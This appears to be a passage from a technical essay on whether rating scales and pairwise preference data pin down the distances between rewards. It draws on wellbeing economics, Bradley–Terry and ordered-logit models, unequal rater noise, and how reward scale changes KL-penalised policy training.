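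Among the 883 people who passed the attention and comprehension checks, the average cost was 0.174 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.161 to 0.187). This figure includes two corrections. Respondents with nearly even spacing who confirmed that they meant equal steps were given a cost of 0, and an effort model was used to adjust for people who stopped before reaching the positions they intended. About 36 per cent of respondents wanted equal steps, about another third had costs below 0.2, and very few had costs above 0.5. Education, ethnicity and other personal characteristics together explained less than 6 per cent of the variation.

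Other methods gave broadly similar results:

| Method | Respondents | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Placing the categories on a line | 883 | 0.174 |
| Comparison with people told to use equal steps | 584 | 0.119 |
| Stating the size of each gap | 508 | 0.124 |
| Rating one's height, then giving the actual figure | 976 and 1,147 | 0.140 and 0.137 |
| Rating one's weight, then giving the actual figure | 976 and 1,147 | 0.235 and 0.171 |

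For height and weight, the average measurement in each category shows how far apart the categories are in a known unit. These distances apply to life satisfaction only if people use rating scales in much the same way whatever they are rating.

The slider task could overstate or understate how unevenly people space the points on a scale. Its measure of departure from equal spacing can't be negative, so careless slider placement can make a respondent who has equal steps in mind look non-linear. But some people may space the sliders equally because it is the tidiest answer, even if they didn't use the scale that way. The task also assumes that people can judge distances between levels of satisfaction, and someone who doubts this will see the slider positions as just another rating.

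Kaiser and Lepinteur treat 0.20 as a rough upper bound on the average cost and call the departure from linearity mild, which understates it a little. On an eleven-point scale, a cost of 0.174 means the standard deviation of the step widths is about half the average width, so one step can easily be three times as wide as another.

### How often published findings reverse

Kaiser and Lepinteur applied this benchmark to over 40,000 estimates from more than 80 economics papers, most of them about wellbeing. When only plausible scales count, the share of wellbeing estimates that can change sign falls from about 60 per cent to about 25 per cent. Two other ways of measuring the cost give 28 and 30 per cent instead of 25. Estimates about other subjects can change sign too. In papers from the five leading economics journals, 41 per cent of estimates about wellbeing reverse under some scale, compared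 with 58 per cent for trust and 56 per cent for attitudes to risk.

Many of these reversals affect estimates that were already close to zero. Almost none of the results discussed in the papers' text and significant at the 5 per cent level change sign under a plausible scale. The size of an estimate relative to its standard error predicts reversals far better than any feature of the study's design. The same probably applies to comparisons between policies.

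*Measuring the Unmeasurable?* changed its conclusion about statistical significance between versions. The July 2025 abstract, which reported over 30,000 estimates, described statistical inference as unreliable even under modest departures from linearity. The June 2026 version describes significance as largely robust. Both descriptions are possible because robustness depends on the original p-value. In the 2026 figures, about 85 per cent of results with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 lose significance under plausible scales, while about 95 per cent of those below 0.001 remain significant at the 5 per cent level on any scale.

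In both versions, relative magnitudes depend heavily on how the scale is read. Averaged across the nine studies that estimate the effects of both unemployment and income, the harm from unemployment is two to five times the benefit of a one-unit rise in log income if only plausible scales are included, and one to ten times if all scales are. In a separate analysis of 1.2 million Americans, no scale makes unemployment look beneficial. But the yearly income needed to offset unemployment for someone on the median income ranges from about $186,000 to $312,000 across scales with a cost of up to 0.20.

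Developers rely on the relative sizes of improvements whenever they trade one for another, as NVIDIA did when it added up helpfulness, correctness and coherence with fixed weights. In the earlier example of two updates to a policy, the first update's gain was between one and three times the second's, depending on the labels. A cost limit of 0.20 narrows this to between about 1.8 and 2.4 times. That range includes 2, so a developer still can't tell whether the first update is worth twice the price of the second.

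### Equal steps and left skew

Kaiser, who also designed the cost function, and Vendrik had already argued in 2020 that people use rating scales in a nearly linear way. They point out that some of the alternatives are extreme. For example, replacing each answer on a scale from 0 to 10 with its exponential makes the top step over 8,000 times as wide as the bottom one. This is a good argument against steep curves, but it doesn't exclude the gentle ones that reverse the ranking in the five-point example.

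A theoretical argument for equal steps comes from the economist Bernard van Praag. Suppose a rater wants to convey as much as possible, and so chooses thresholds that minimise the expected squared error when someone infers the underlying quantity from the category. If the rater expects every level of that quantity to be equally common, equal steps are the best choice.

Van Praag also tested the idea in 1991 by having 361 people place five verbal labels, from "very bad" to "very good", between 1 and 1,000, and then express the same labels as lines of different lengths. Rescaled to between 0 and 1, the average positions in the number task were 0.09, 0.20, 0.47, 0.67 and 0.87. The formula above gives 0.17 for the number task and 0.15 for the line task, close to the results for life satisfaction. In both tasks, the smallest gap was between "very bad" and "bad".

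In another experiment, Studer (2012) compared Dutch respondents' happiness on a continuous slider with their answers on a ten-point scale. Except at the bottom, where there were few answers, each step was between 0.4 and 1.8 times as wide as the one below it. P and Q tie when each step is 0.68 times as wide as the one below it, which is within that range. However, Studer's steps didn't shrink or grow steadily, and steady shrinking is what favours P.

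The evidence is weaker for scales with few categories. Kaiser and Vendrik matched an American happiness question with three answers to a ten-point question on life satisfaction. The step from "pretty happy" to "very happy" was 0.62 times as large as the step below it, which corresponds to a cost of 0.23. This estimate assumes that the ten-point scale is linear and that the two questions measure nearly the same thing. A similar comparison in 14 European countries found roughly equal steps on a four-category scale.

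Bond and Lang's "Tolstoy assumption", that misery varies more than happiness, is compatible with equal steps, because the distribution of people across equally wide categories can still be skewed. In the American life satisfaction data, most answers are between 7 and 9, with a thin tail reaching down to 1, so the distribution is skewed to the left even when the scale is read with equal steps.

Fitting a normal distribution to the same answers makes the upper categories about twice as wide as the lower ones, with the lower thresholds about 0.4 standard deviations apart and the highest about 0.8. Bond and Lang's scale −exp(−cX) makes the steps roughly equal again when c times the standard deviation is about 0.2. Matching the skew of American incomes, one of their reference points, requires a value of about 1.29. The evidence for near-linear scales therefore supports skew in the direction Bond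 and Lang prefer, but much less skew than they allow.

Kaiser and Vendrik also consider left skew plausible, partly because the answers on Studer's slider were skewed that way. They see no reason why happiness should be as skewed as incomes, since an extra dollar brings less happiness the richer a person is.

Stronger left skew would also overturn results that few people find puzzling. Bond and Lang found that, on the normal scale, men's happiness dips in middle age in most of 16 European countries, in line with earlier research. With c at −2, the dip remains in at most four countries. Someone who adopts that scale because it removes the Easterlin paradox must also accept this result.

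### Judging the five-point example

Reversing the ranking of P and Q requires a scale with a cost of 0.22, just above the 0.20 that Kaiser and Lepinteur use as a rough limit. By that standard, Q narrowly keeps its lead. But nearly a third of respondents in the slider task had a cost above 0.20, so a single rater might well use a scale that uneven.

The comparison also needs care because the benchmark comes from an eleven-point scale. The cost equals the standard deviation of the steps divided by the average step and by √(K − 2), where K is the number of categories. Since √(K − 2) is 3 for eleven categories but only 1.73 for five, the same relative variation in steps produces a higher cost on a five-point scale. The standard deviation of the steps in the reversing scale is 38 per cent of the average step, which is less than the 52 per cent behind the measured average cost of 0.174.

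Whether the benchmark carries over depends on how the step widths vary. If wide and narrow steps alternate irregularly, they partly cancel when we merge eleven categories into five, and the cost stays near 0.19. If the steps shrink smoothly from bottom to top, merging preserves that pattern and the cost rises to about 0.29, which would put P ahead.

Kaiser and Lepinteur found that differences in spacing between respondents are largely idiosyncratic, which favours irregular spacing. These differences tend to cancel in an average over many raters. A bend that all raters share doesn't cancel, though, and Kaiser and Lepinteur could not determine the shape of the scale that people have in common.

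Van Praag's experiments are a more direct check because they used five categories. With his spacing, Q leads by 0.15 in the number task and 0.19 in the line task, slightly more than with equal steps. P would lead only if the steps at the bottom were wide, but his respondents put "very bad" close to "bad". For ordinary differences in quality, Q's lead is therefore more likely to hold than to reverse, but a developer should check how the raters use the scale before relying on it.

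### Dangerous answers and crowded top categories

Life satisfaction differs from the quality of AI outputs in ways that affect both ends of the scale. The lowest category may include both useless and deadly answers, so a rater asked to place that category on a line has to choose one point for both.

If the other steps are equal, P overtakes Q once the average response rated 1 is more than 3.3 steps worse than a response rated 2. This scale has a cost of 0.37, far above the benchmark. But if nine in ten of the responses rated 1 are one step worse than a 2 and the tenth is dangerous, the average passes 3.3 steps once the dangerous response is about 24 steps worse than a 2. Many developers would consider a wrong drug dose even worse than that.

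There is a reason to treat the bottom step differently from the others, which the cost function deliberately doesn't do. The size of that step also depends on how much harm an answer causes, and raters' sense of spacing is a poor guide to harm. Even if every rater uses equal steps, a developer who wants an average to reflect harm has to decide how much worse a dangerous answer is.

Strong models create a different problem at the top of the scale. Van Praag's argument for equal steps assumed that every level is equally common, but raters of strong models see mostly good responses. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1, the frequency of responses is proportional to their quality, and a rater has only two categories. The threshold that minimises the expected squared error lies halfway between the average qualities of the two categories. This threshold is 0.62 instead of 0.5, so the upper category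 is narrower than the lower one.

The same reasoning with five categories gives narrow steps at the top and wide ones at the bottom, which is the pattern that favours P. We can't tell from this whether raters adjust their thresholds. If they don't, most responses from strong models end up in the top category, and the ratings no longer show which of those responses are better.

### Testing whether raters share thresholds

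Even with an agreed limit on the spacing, raters may apply different thresholds. Bond and Lang's test of fitted thresholds, described earlier, rejected the hypothesis that disabled and non-disabled people in Britain share a reporting function.

In the 2016 manuscript, Bond and Lang found that disabled people and others had similar thresholds in the middle of the seven-point scale, but the two highest thresholds were clearly lower for disabled people. The test statistic was 186, and anything above 9.5 would reject equal thresholds at the 5 per cent level. According to the model, 7.2 per cent of disabled people called themselves completely satisfied, but only 0.8 per cent would have done so using other people's thresholds.

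The rejection could also mean that the normal model is wrong, so ratings of something with a known unit give clearer evidence. An international survey asked people to place themselves in one of ten income groups within their own country. In New Zealand 32 per cent chose the top three groups, compared with 9 per cent in Australia, although income inequality is nearly the same in both countries. Bond and Lang conclude that Australians and New Zealanders probably use different reporting functions.

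Rating AI outputs blind makes the test more informative, because the thresholds should then be the same for both policies. In the five-point example, with the two lowest thresholds set at 0 and 1, the fitted upper two are 2.33 and 4.00 for P and 2.39 and 5.23 for Q. With enough ratings to rule out chance, this mismatch would be evidence against the normal model, unless raters' standards vary with some visible feature, such as length, that differs between the policies.

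Inconsistent rating can also distort the comparison. Suppose raters' errors are normally distributed and average zero. If the errors vary equally for both policies, they add the same amount to the variance of each policy's ratings, so the difference between the variances doesn't change, and neither does the value of c at which a lognormal scale reverses the ranking. But if raters are less consistent when judging one policy's long or technical answers, the errors add more to that policy's variance, and the estimated c is wrong.

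Researchers sometimes try to align thresholds by having everyone rate the same short descriptions of people, called vignettes. According to Bond and Lang, this works only if respondents judge the descriptions by the standards they apply to themselves, and if each description represents the same level of happiness to everyone. For AI outputs, a shared set of responses can replace the vignettes. The first condition is then easier to meet, because raters aren't rating themselves. The second still fails if raters disagree about what makes an answer good.

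Even complete agreement on thresholds wouldn't determine the latent scale. Raters who share thresholds on one scale also share them on its exponential, so a test for shared thresholds gives the same result on both.

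## What pairwise choices identify that ratings do not

Developers can avoid rating scales by showing people two responses to the same prompt and asking which is better. There are then no categories whose spacing they could get wrong. But a reward model trained on such choices still gives every response a number, and the distances between those numbers come from how often people choose one response over another.

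### The Bradley–Terry model

Most reward models for pairwise choices use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(y) is the reward of response y, then:

P(people choose y over y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′)))

Solving for the gap in reward gives:

r(y) − r(y′) = log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the share of choices that y wins. A response that wins half the time has no lead. One that wins 75 per cent of the time leads by 1.10, one that wins 90 per cent leads by 2.20, and one that wins 99 per cent leads by 4.60. A 90 per cent win therefore counts exactly as much as two 75 per cent wins.

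The link function, here the logistic curve, turns a reward gap into a choice probability. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) give the usual justification for it in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. People perceive each response's reward plus a random error, and they choose the response with the higher total. If the errors are independent and follow the same Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the difference between two errors is logistic, which gives the Bradley–Terry formula. Normally distributed errors give a normal link instead, as in the older model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927.

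The distances are thus in units of the error's spread, as in the ordered logit. Equal choice frequencies mean equal gaps in reward if and only if that spread is the same for every pair of responses.

Choices also don't determine the zero point, because adding the same amount to the rewards of both responses doesn't change the predicted choice. *ResponseRank* (2025) cites the classical result that the scores of a fixed set of items are determined up to one added constant if a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. A response that has won all its comparisons breaks this condition, and its estimated score grows without limit. People rarely compare responses to different prompts, so each prompt has its own unknown constant. As noted earlier, these constants don't affect the ranking of policies.

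Some choice data don't fit the Bradley–Terry formula. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) that the data fit if and only if each response has a positive strength and the odds of choosing one response over another equal the ratio of their strengths. The odds therefore multiply, so if the first response beats the second by 3 to 1 and the second beats the third by 3 to 1, the first must beat the third by 9 to 1. When the data break this rule, training finds the Bradley–Terry probabilities that are closest on average to the real ones, with more weight on pairs that appear more often in the data.

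How often raters compare each pair can then decide the ranking. In the earlier cycle of three policies, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in five of nine comparisons. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these comparisons gives each policy one score. If raters compare all pairs equally often, the policies tie. If they compare A with B twice as often as the other pairs, A comes first and B last. If they compare B with C twice as often, B comes first and C last.

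### Noisy and noiseless comparisons

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, how often people mistakenly choose the worse response indicates how much better the other one is. If people always chose the better response, it would win every comparison however small its lead, and the choices would reveal only the order of the responses.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) work out which reward functions cannot be distinguished using each kind of data, even in unlimited amounts. They then check whether those reward functions would all lead to the same result in a given use. In their setting, people compare recorded stretches of behaviour in a multi-step task.

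Suppose the choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with a known amount of noise. If people compare stretches of any length, including single steps and empty stretches, their choices determine the reward of every possible step exactly. The known noise fixes the unit, and comparisons with an empty stretch, whose reward is 0, fix the zero. If people compare only complete runs from the start of the task, their choices determine each run's total reward only up to a constant shared by all runs, which cannot change how policies rank.

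Noiseless comparisons determine less about the rewards than noisy ones, and how much less depends on the task. In some tasks they determine the step rewards up to a common multiplier, because the order of many different sums constrains the individual rewards. In others, any increasing transformation of the step rewards that keeps zero at zero would fit the comparisons equally well. Skalse and colleagues conclude that noiseless comparisons are not enough to find the best policy when outcomes involve chance. They are also not enough when policies pick their responses at random.

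Skalse and colleagues add that their result for noisy choices relies "very heavily on the precise structure of the decision noise" and on infinite data. The need for infinite data matters most for lopsided pairs. If a response wins 90 of 100 comparisons, its lead could be anywhere from about 1.7 to 3.2 because of ordinary sampling error. If it wins all 100, its lead is probably above 3.5, but the comparisons set no upper limit.

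### When the link function is unknown

Nobody has shown that human choices follow a logistic curve, and a ranking can reverse depending on the link, the function used to convert choice rates into reward differences. Suppose people choose policy A over policy B 99 per cent of the time on one prompt, and B over A 75 per cent of the time on each of four others. If the reward differences are added across prompts, a logistic link ranks A higher (4.60 to 4.39), while a probit link ranks B higher (2.70 to 2.33).

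| | Logistic link | Normal link |
|---|---|---|
| Lead behind a 99% win | 4.60 | 2.33 |
| Lead behind a 75% win | 1.10 | 0.67 |
| A's total lead, on one prompt | 4.60 | 2.33 |
| B's total lead, on four prompts | 4.39 | 2.70 |
| Policy with the higher mean | A | B |

Large errors are rarer under the normal distribution, so a smaller lead is enough to win 99 per cent of the time. The two columns use different units, but this doesn't affect the order within each column.

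Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, shows that choices can reveal the link as well as the reward. He assumes that the probability of choosing a response increases with its lead in reward and that the same link applies to every prompt, but he leaves the link's shape open. Econometricians have studied such models since the 1970s to analyse choices among goods or ways of travelling, and Kallus applies them to training AI policies.

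Any one pair of responses reveals little about the link, because we can distort the reward gap and let the link compensate. With three responses to the same prompt, the gaps have to add up. The first response's lead over the third is its lead over the second plus the second's lead over the third. Suppose a reading of the data replaces every true gap u by m(u), where m is some increasing function. The new gaps must add up too, so for all gaps u and v:

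m(u) + m(v) = m(u + v)

This is Cauchy's functional equation. If it holds throughout an interval around zero, the only increasing solutions are m(u) = a · u with a positive constant a. Cubing the gaps fails, for example, because two gaps of 1 add up to a gap of 2, but their cubes add up to 2, not 8. If every prompt had only two possible responses, cubing would be allowed, because the gap would only have to change sign when the responses were swapped.

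Suppose the first response beats the second 75 per cent of the time, and the second beats the third 75 per cent of the time. The logistic link then predicts that the first beats the third 90.0 per cent of the time, and the normal link predicts 91.1 per cent. This difference is so small that, even if we knew the two 75 per cent figures exactly, we would need roughly 2,800 comparisons of the first and third responses to separate the predictions by two standard errors. A developer would have to pool comparisons from many prompts, which is valid only if the same link applies to all of them.

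Kallus shows that choices determine the reward up to one positive multiplier shared by all prompts and one added constant per prompt. Skalse and Abate's theorem implies that these are the only changes to the reward that never alter the ranking of policies that answer once. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* also proves this, starting from a developer's preferences between whole models. So if Kallus's assumptions hold, enough choices determine which of any two policies has the higher mean reward.

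Kallus wants to find the policy with the highest mean reward among those within a fixed distance of a reference policy, usually the model before training. The unknown multiplier doesn't matter here either, because doubling all rewards doesn't change the distance limit. He also proves that a small error in the reward, after allowing for the multiplier and the constants, leads to a correspondingly small error in the policy.

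The argument needs several assumptions:

- The same link applies to every prompt and every pair of responses, so the error doesn't depend on what people are comparing.
- Choices depend on differences in the same reward whose mean developers want to maximise.
- The possible data include enough triples. For every gap in the relevant range and every small second gap, some prompt has three responses with those two gaps, and all three pairs could appear in the data.
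- Reward gaps are bounded, and the data cover the responses that the reference policy would give.
- The limit on distance from the reference policy is binding, and the best policy within it is one that the developer can train.

The condition on triples covers pairs that could appear in the data, whether or not they do, so a dataset with two responses per prompt, like HelpSteer2, might meet it. But nobody has compared three responses to the same prompt in such a dataset, so whether gaps add up can only be checked using a reward model that generalises from similar prompts.

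Kallus tested his methods against direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train a policy on choices without a separate reward model, which assumes the logistic link. In a simulation with ten possible responses and 1,000 choices, all methods did well when the link was logistic. DPO got worse as the link moved away from logistic, while one of Kallus's methods stayed ahead of DPO throughout. Under the most distorted link tested, a lead of 1 wins about 56 per cent of choices and a lead of 2 wins about 94 per cent. The Bradley–Terry formula converts those shares to leads of 0.24 and 2.76, so the second lead appears more than eleven times as large as the first, although it is only twice as large.

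A second experiment with a small language model and 5,000 prompts showed a similar pattern, though Kallus says it is too small for more than a qualitative reading. In both experiments, a computer generated the choices using one link for all prompts. The experiments are therefore good evidence that using a wrong link does harm, but not that people's choices share a link.

The assumption about differences deserves as much attention as the one about a common link. In Pukdee and colleagues' terms, the Bradley–Terry reward is the logarithm of a response's strength. Suppose three responses have strengths 1, 4 and 10. The middle one beats the worst 80 per cent of the time, and the best beats the middle one 71 per cent of the time. One policy always gives the middle response, and another gives the worst or the best with equal probability. The first policy has the higher average log strength (1.39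 against 1.15), but the second has the higher average strength (5.5 against 4).

Both scales fit the choices perfectly. Kallus's theorem selects the logarithmic scale because it assumes that people respond to differences in reward. If they respond to ratios, as people roughly do when comparing weights, the same choices identify the logarithm of what they value. The distances that an ordered probit estimates from repeated ratings have the same weakness.

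### An impossibility theorem for ordinal choices

Parker Whitfill and Stewy Slocum seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. They prove that no algorithm can always find the model a developer likes best if its data record only which of two responses is better.

The proof needs two models and two prompts. The first model gives the better response to prompt 1, and the second gives the better response to prompt 2. One developer cares more about prompt 1 and prefers the first model, while another cares more about prompt 2 and prefers the second. They agree on which response is better for each prompt, so they produce identical data. An algorithm must then pick the same model for both developers, so one of them gets the model they don't prefer.

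Such trade-offs occur in training. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* followed 100 validation examples through a DPO run and found that 27 per cent ended with a higher loss than they started with, although the average loss fell. This suggests that improving the fit to some examples worsened it for others, though a higher loss doesn't necessarily mean a worse response.

The theorem and Kallus's result assume different data. In the theorem, the better response always wins, so the data don't show how much better it is. Kallus's result relies on how often each response is chosen. If two developers weigh the prompts differently but choose with the same link function, the one who cares more about prompt 1 will choose the better response there more consistently, so their data will differ and the theorem's proof no longer works. Skalse and colleagues find the same contrast between noiseless and noisy comparisons.

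Whitfill and Slocum anticipate an appeal to choice frequencies. One of their two replies is that real datasets usually compare any two responses only once, which reveals no frequency. This is a serious practical problem but not a decisive one, because a reward model can learn from one choice on each of many similar pairs, and Kallus's theorems assume only one choice per pair, provided that the set of reward functions under consideration isn't too flexible.

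Suppose two responses to a prompt are identical except that one corrects an obvious spelling mistake. On a different prompt, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. The better response wins almost every time in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model treats the two improvements as equally important.

Part of the difficulty is statistical, because the size of a lead is hard to estimate when one response almost always wins. If both improvements win all of 1,000 comparisons, each lead is probably above 5.8, and the medical one could be 6 or 600. But more data wouldn't solve the problem. People choose the corrected spelling almost every time because the mistake is easy to see, not because it matters much. They judge that pair with very little error, so even a small lead wins consistently. This violates the assumption of a common link,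 so Kallus's theorem doesn't apply. Whitfill and Slocum propose asking people how much they would pay for the better response.

### Unequal noise across prompts

The medical example is extreme, but much smaller differences in noise can reverse a ranking. None of these papers includes such a case, but we can derive one from the formulas.

Suppose policies A and B each give one response to each of two prompts. Raters choose A's response 80 per cent of the time on prompt 1, and B's response 70 per cent of the time on prompt 2. If the error on a prompt is s times as large as in the standard logistic model, the formula for the gap becomes:

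r(y) − r(y′) = s · log(p / (1 − p))

| | Equal noise | Twice the noise on prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A's lead on prompt 1 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| B's lead on prompt 2 | 0.85 | 1.69 |
| Policy with the higher mean | A, by 0.27 | B, by 0.15 |

The order changes when the noise on prompt 2 reaches about 1.64 times that on prompt 1. That could easily happen if prompt 1 asks for a short factual answer and prompt 2 for a long technical one that raters find hard to judge. If both prompts share a symmetric link, A leads whatever the link's shape, because 80 per cent is a bigger win than 70 per cent, so B can lead only if the noise differs between the prompts.

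More comparisons on the same two prompts would not help, because doubling all the reward gaps on one prompt along with its noise leaves every choice probability the same. Adding up gaps still works within a prompt, so with enough responses we can learn that one improvement is twice as large as another. But without Kallus's common link, each prompt has its own unit, and we can't compare the sizes of improvements across prompts.

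With more prompts, we can measure how robust a ranking is to unequal noise by adding up the Bradley–Terry leads on the prompts that A wins, doing the same for B, and dividing the larger total by the smaller. This ratio, 1.64 here, is how many times noisier the trailing policy's winning prompts would have to be than the others for the two policies to tie. If A wins most choices on every prompt, no pattern of noise across prompts can put B ahead. The formula applies directly only when each policy gives one fixed response per prompt, because when responses vary, a win rate averages over different gaps.

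Kallus discusses a more general model, from the econometrician Charles Manski, in which the error can have a different distribution for every comparison. It requires only that the better response win more than half the time. Choices then reveal little more than which response is better. If the reward is a weighted sum of measured features, however, the pattern of wins and losses can also determine the relative weights. Kallus doubts that this extends to reward functions as flexible as those of language models.

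Fang and colleagues allow each response to have its own spread. In their model, people perceive a response's quality as a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation s, and the choice probability depends on:

(r(y) − r(y′)) / √(s(y)² + s(y′)²)

As in the ordered probit, multiplying all means and standard deviations by the same number changes no probability. But people compare responses only within a prompt, so each prompt can have its own multiplier without changing any probability. Using different multipliers can reverse a ranking, as in the table. Fang and colleagues fix the scale with two rough quality labels for each response.

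Their model predicted preferences better than Bradley–Terry on four datasets in which annotators often disagreed. This may mean that the noise really differs between responses, although the model also had the advantage of the extra labels.

Some of the noise in these models is disagreement between people, and when people disagree, the model that wins most choices can be worse for the average user. Suppose that 70 per cent of users gain 1 from B's response compared with A's, and 30 per cent lose 4. B wins 70 per cent of choices, but the average user is better off with A by 0.5. The Bradley–Terry model can represent the minority only by making B's lead smaller.

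### Graded choices

Raters can also grade how much better a response is. Grades such as "slightly better" and "much better" could distinguish the spelling correction from the medical one even if raters always prefer the corrected response. But these grades are also an ordinal scale, so someone has to decide how far apart they are.

Developers used to set the spacing between preference grades by hand. Afsharrad and colleagues describe how Meta, for its Llama 2 models, tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for four grades from "significantly better" to "negligibly better". Training pushed the better response's reward above the other's by more than the margin. Another method treats the four grades as choice probabilities of 95, 85, 75 and 65 per cent, which correspond to reward differences of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62 under the Bradley–Terry formula. The margins are evenly spaced, while these differences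 are further apart at the top. Neither method has evidence from raters for its spacing.

Afsharrad and colleagues use an ordered logit model that learns the thresholds between grades together with the rewards. They trained it on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, whose raters used seven grades from −3 to 3. They prove that if swapping two responses only changes the sign of the grade, the thresholds must be symmetric around zero. Requiring this symmetry usually improved the results.

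The symmetric version beat all three hand-set methods in 7 of 12 combinations of dataset, base model and benchmark. This advantage is modest, and such benchmarks mostly do not measure the distances between rewards. When Afsharrad and colleagues shifted every training grade by one level, the average RewardBench score stayed between 0.81 and 0.85, compared with 0.84 for clean data.

Predicting the grades themselves is a better test of the learned distances. On 448 new examples, the model predicted the exact grade 30 per cent of the time and came within one level 73 per cent of the time. Afsharrad and colleagues also fitted thresholds afterwards to reward models trained with the hand-set methods, and the best of these reached 16 per cent for exact grades and 49 per cent within one level. The grades evidently contain information about distance that the other methods lose.

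Afsharrad and colleagues also report that their model's mistakes were much less severe than those of an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, with an average gap of 0.50 rather than 3.83 when the wrong response ranked higher. This comparison is less convincing because the two models may not use the same unit. The penalty on large thresholds may shrink the gaps on correct answers too. Dividing each model's average gap on mistakes by its typical gap would be fairer.

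The model assumes one error distribution and one set of thresholds for all prompts, so unequal noise can still produce a wrong ranking. In the two-prompt example, suppose raters say "much better" whenever they perceive a gap of more than 1, and the noise on prompt 2 is twice as large. B's true lead on prompt 2 is 1.69, larger than A's lead of 1.39 on prompt 1. But an ordered logit fitted with equal noise and the same thresholds for both prompts estimates B's lead at only about 1.11, and so wrongly ranks A first.

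The grades contain the information needed to correct this. Whether or not the noise is equal, 70 per cent of raters prefer B's response on prompt 2. The share who would call it "much better" is 46 per cent with equal noise and 59 per cent with twice the noise. In the second case, the log odds are 0.85 for preferring B at all and 0.35 for calling it much better. They differ by 0.5 although the thresholds are 1 apart, so the noise must be 2, and B's lead is twice the first log odds, or 1.69. A model that estimated the noise separately for each prompt could therefore get the ranking right.

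This correction works only if raters mean the same thing by "much better" on both prompts. They may grade relative to the prompt and expect a larger gap when the answers are long and difficult. If they require a gap of 2 on prompt 2, the share who say "much better" falls back to 46 per cent, the same as if the noise were equal, and we can no longer tell from the grades which policy is ahead.

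## When a change of reward scale changes the trained policy

Some ways of improving a policy with a reward model don't use the distances between rewards. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, which they call order consistency. The model must give the better of any two responses the higher reward, even if they answer different prompts.

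A reward model that meets this condition is an increasing transformation of the true reward. Sun and colleagues write that such a transformation "won't affect optimization results", either when picking the best of several sampled responses or in the contextual bandit, the one-step setting described earlier. The claim is right for picking the best response but fails for the most common way of training a policy.

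### Picking the best of n responses

In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Applying an increasing function to the scores keeps their order, so the same response is chosen. Sun and colleagues evaluated their reward models only with best-of-n sampling, in more than 12,000 runs, so their experiments support the claim for best-of-n but don't test it for training.

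Best-of-n also draws the same number of samples for every prompt. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a policy has drifted from the original model. It is the average of log(π/π₀) over the policy's own responses, where π is the policy's probability of a response and π₀ is the original model's. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that the drift of best-of-n is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 4 this bound is about 0.64, regardless of how much reward there is to gain on a prompt. The scale would matter if a developer had to divide a fixed number of samples among prompts, because the developer would then need to compare how much an extra sample would raise the reward on each one.

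### Training with a penalty for drift

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. Developers usually penalise drift from a reference policy, the model as it was before this training, because a policy that moves far away can earn high rewards from the reward model's mistakes. For each prompt, they maximise:

mean reward − β · KL divergence from the reference policy

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution in a few lines. The probabilities must sum to 1, which adds a constant λ to the problem. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives:

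r(y) − β · (log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π(y), we get:

π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

If one response's reward is β higher than another's, training multiplies its odds against the other by e, or about 2.7. The trained policy's probabilities therefore depend on the size of the gaps between rewards. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a developer can undo it by doubling β, but no choice of β can undo a nonlinear transformation of the rewards.

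Developers can also cap the average drift over all prompts and maximise the mean reward under that cap. Mroueh gives the same formula for this case, with one β shared by all prompts. The prompts with the largest gaps in reward then account for most of the drift.

Suppose there are two prompts, each with two possible responses that the reference policy gives equally often. The rewards are 1 and 4 on prompt 1, and 6 and 12 on prompt 2. Taking base-2 logarithms keeps all four rewards in order, but it changes the gap from 3 to 2 on prompt 1 and from 6 to 1 on prompt 2. Let the average drift be 0.22.

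| | Trained on r | Trained on log₂ r |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in reward on prompt 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Gap in reward on prompt 2 | 6 | 1 |
| β that uses up the budget | 3 | 1 |
| Chance of the better response on prompt 1 | 73% | 88% |
| Chance of the better response on prompt 2 | 88% | 73% |

The concave scale moves the larger improvement from prompt 2 to prompt 1. We can't tell which policy is better by comparing means, because each policy has the higher mean on the scale used to train it. On the original scale, the first policy's mean is 7.24 and the second's is 7.01. On the logarithmic scale, the means are 2.46 and 2.54.

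The reward scale also matters within a single prompt if the prompt has at least three responses. Suppose the rewards are 1, 3 and 4, and the reference policy gives each response equally often. With β = 1, the trained policy gives the worst response 3.5 per cent of the time and the best 70.5 per cent. If we replace each reward r with 2ʳ and allow the same KL divergence from the reference policy, the shares are 6.7 and 74.5 per cent. The convex scale produces more of the best response but also nearly twice as much of the worst.

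With a very small β, either policy would give the best response almost every time, so the scale matters less as the penalty gets weaker. Some other limits on drift remove the dependence on scale. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) studies a penalty under which the best policy makes no response more than M times as likely as the reference policy does. The policy that maximises reward under this cap gives the highest-ranked responses M times their reference probability until the total reaches 1. With M = 4, it draws only from the top quarter of the reference policy's responses, which can be identified from their order alone.

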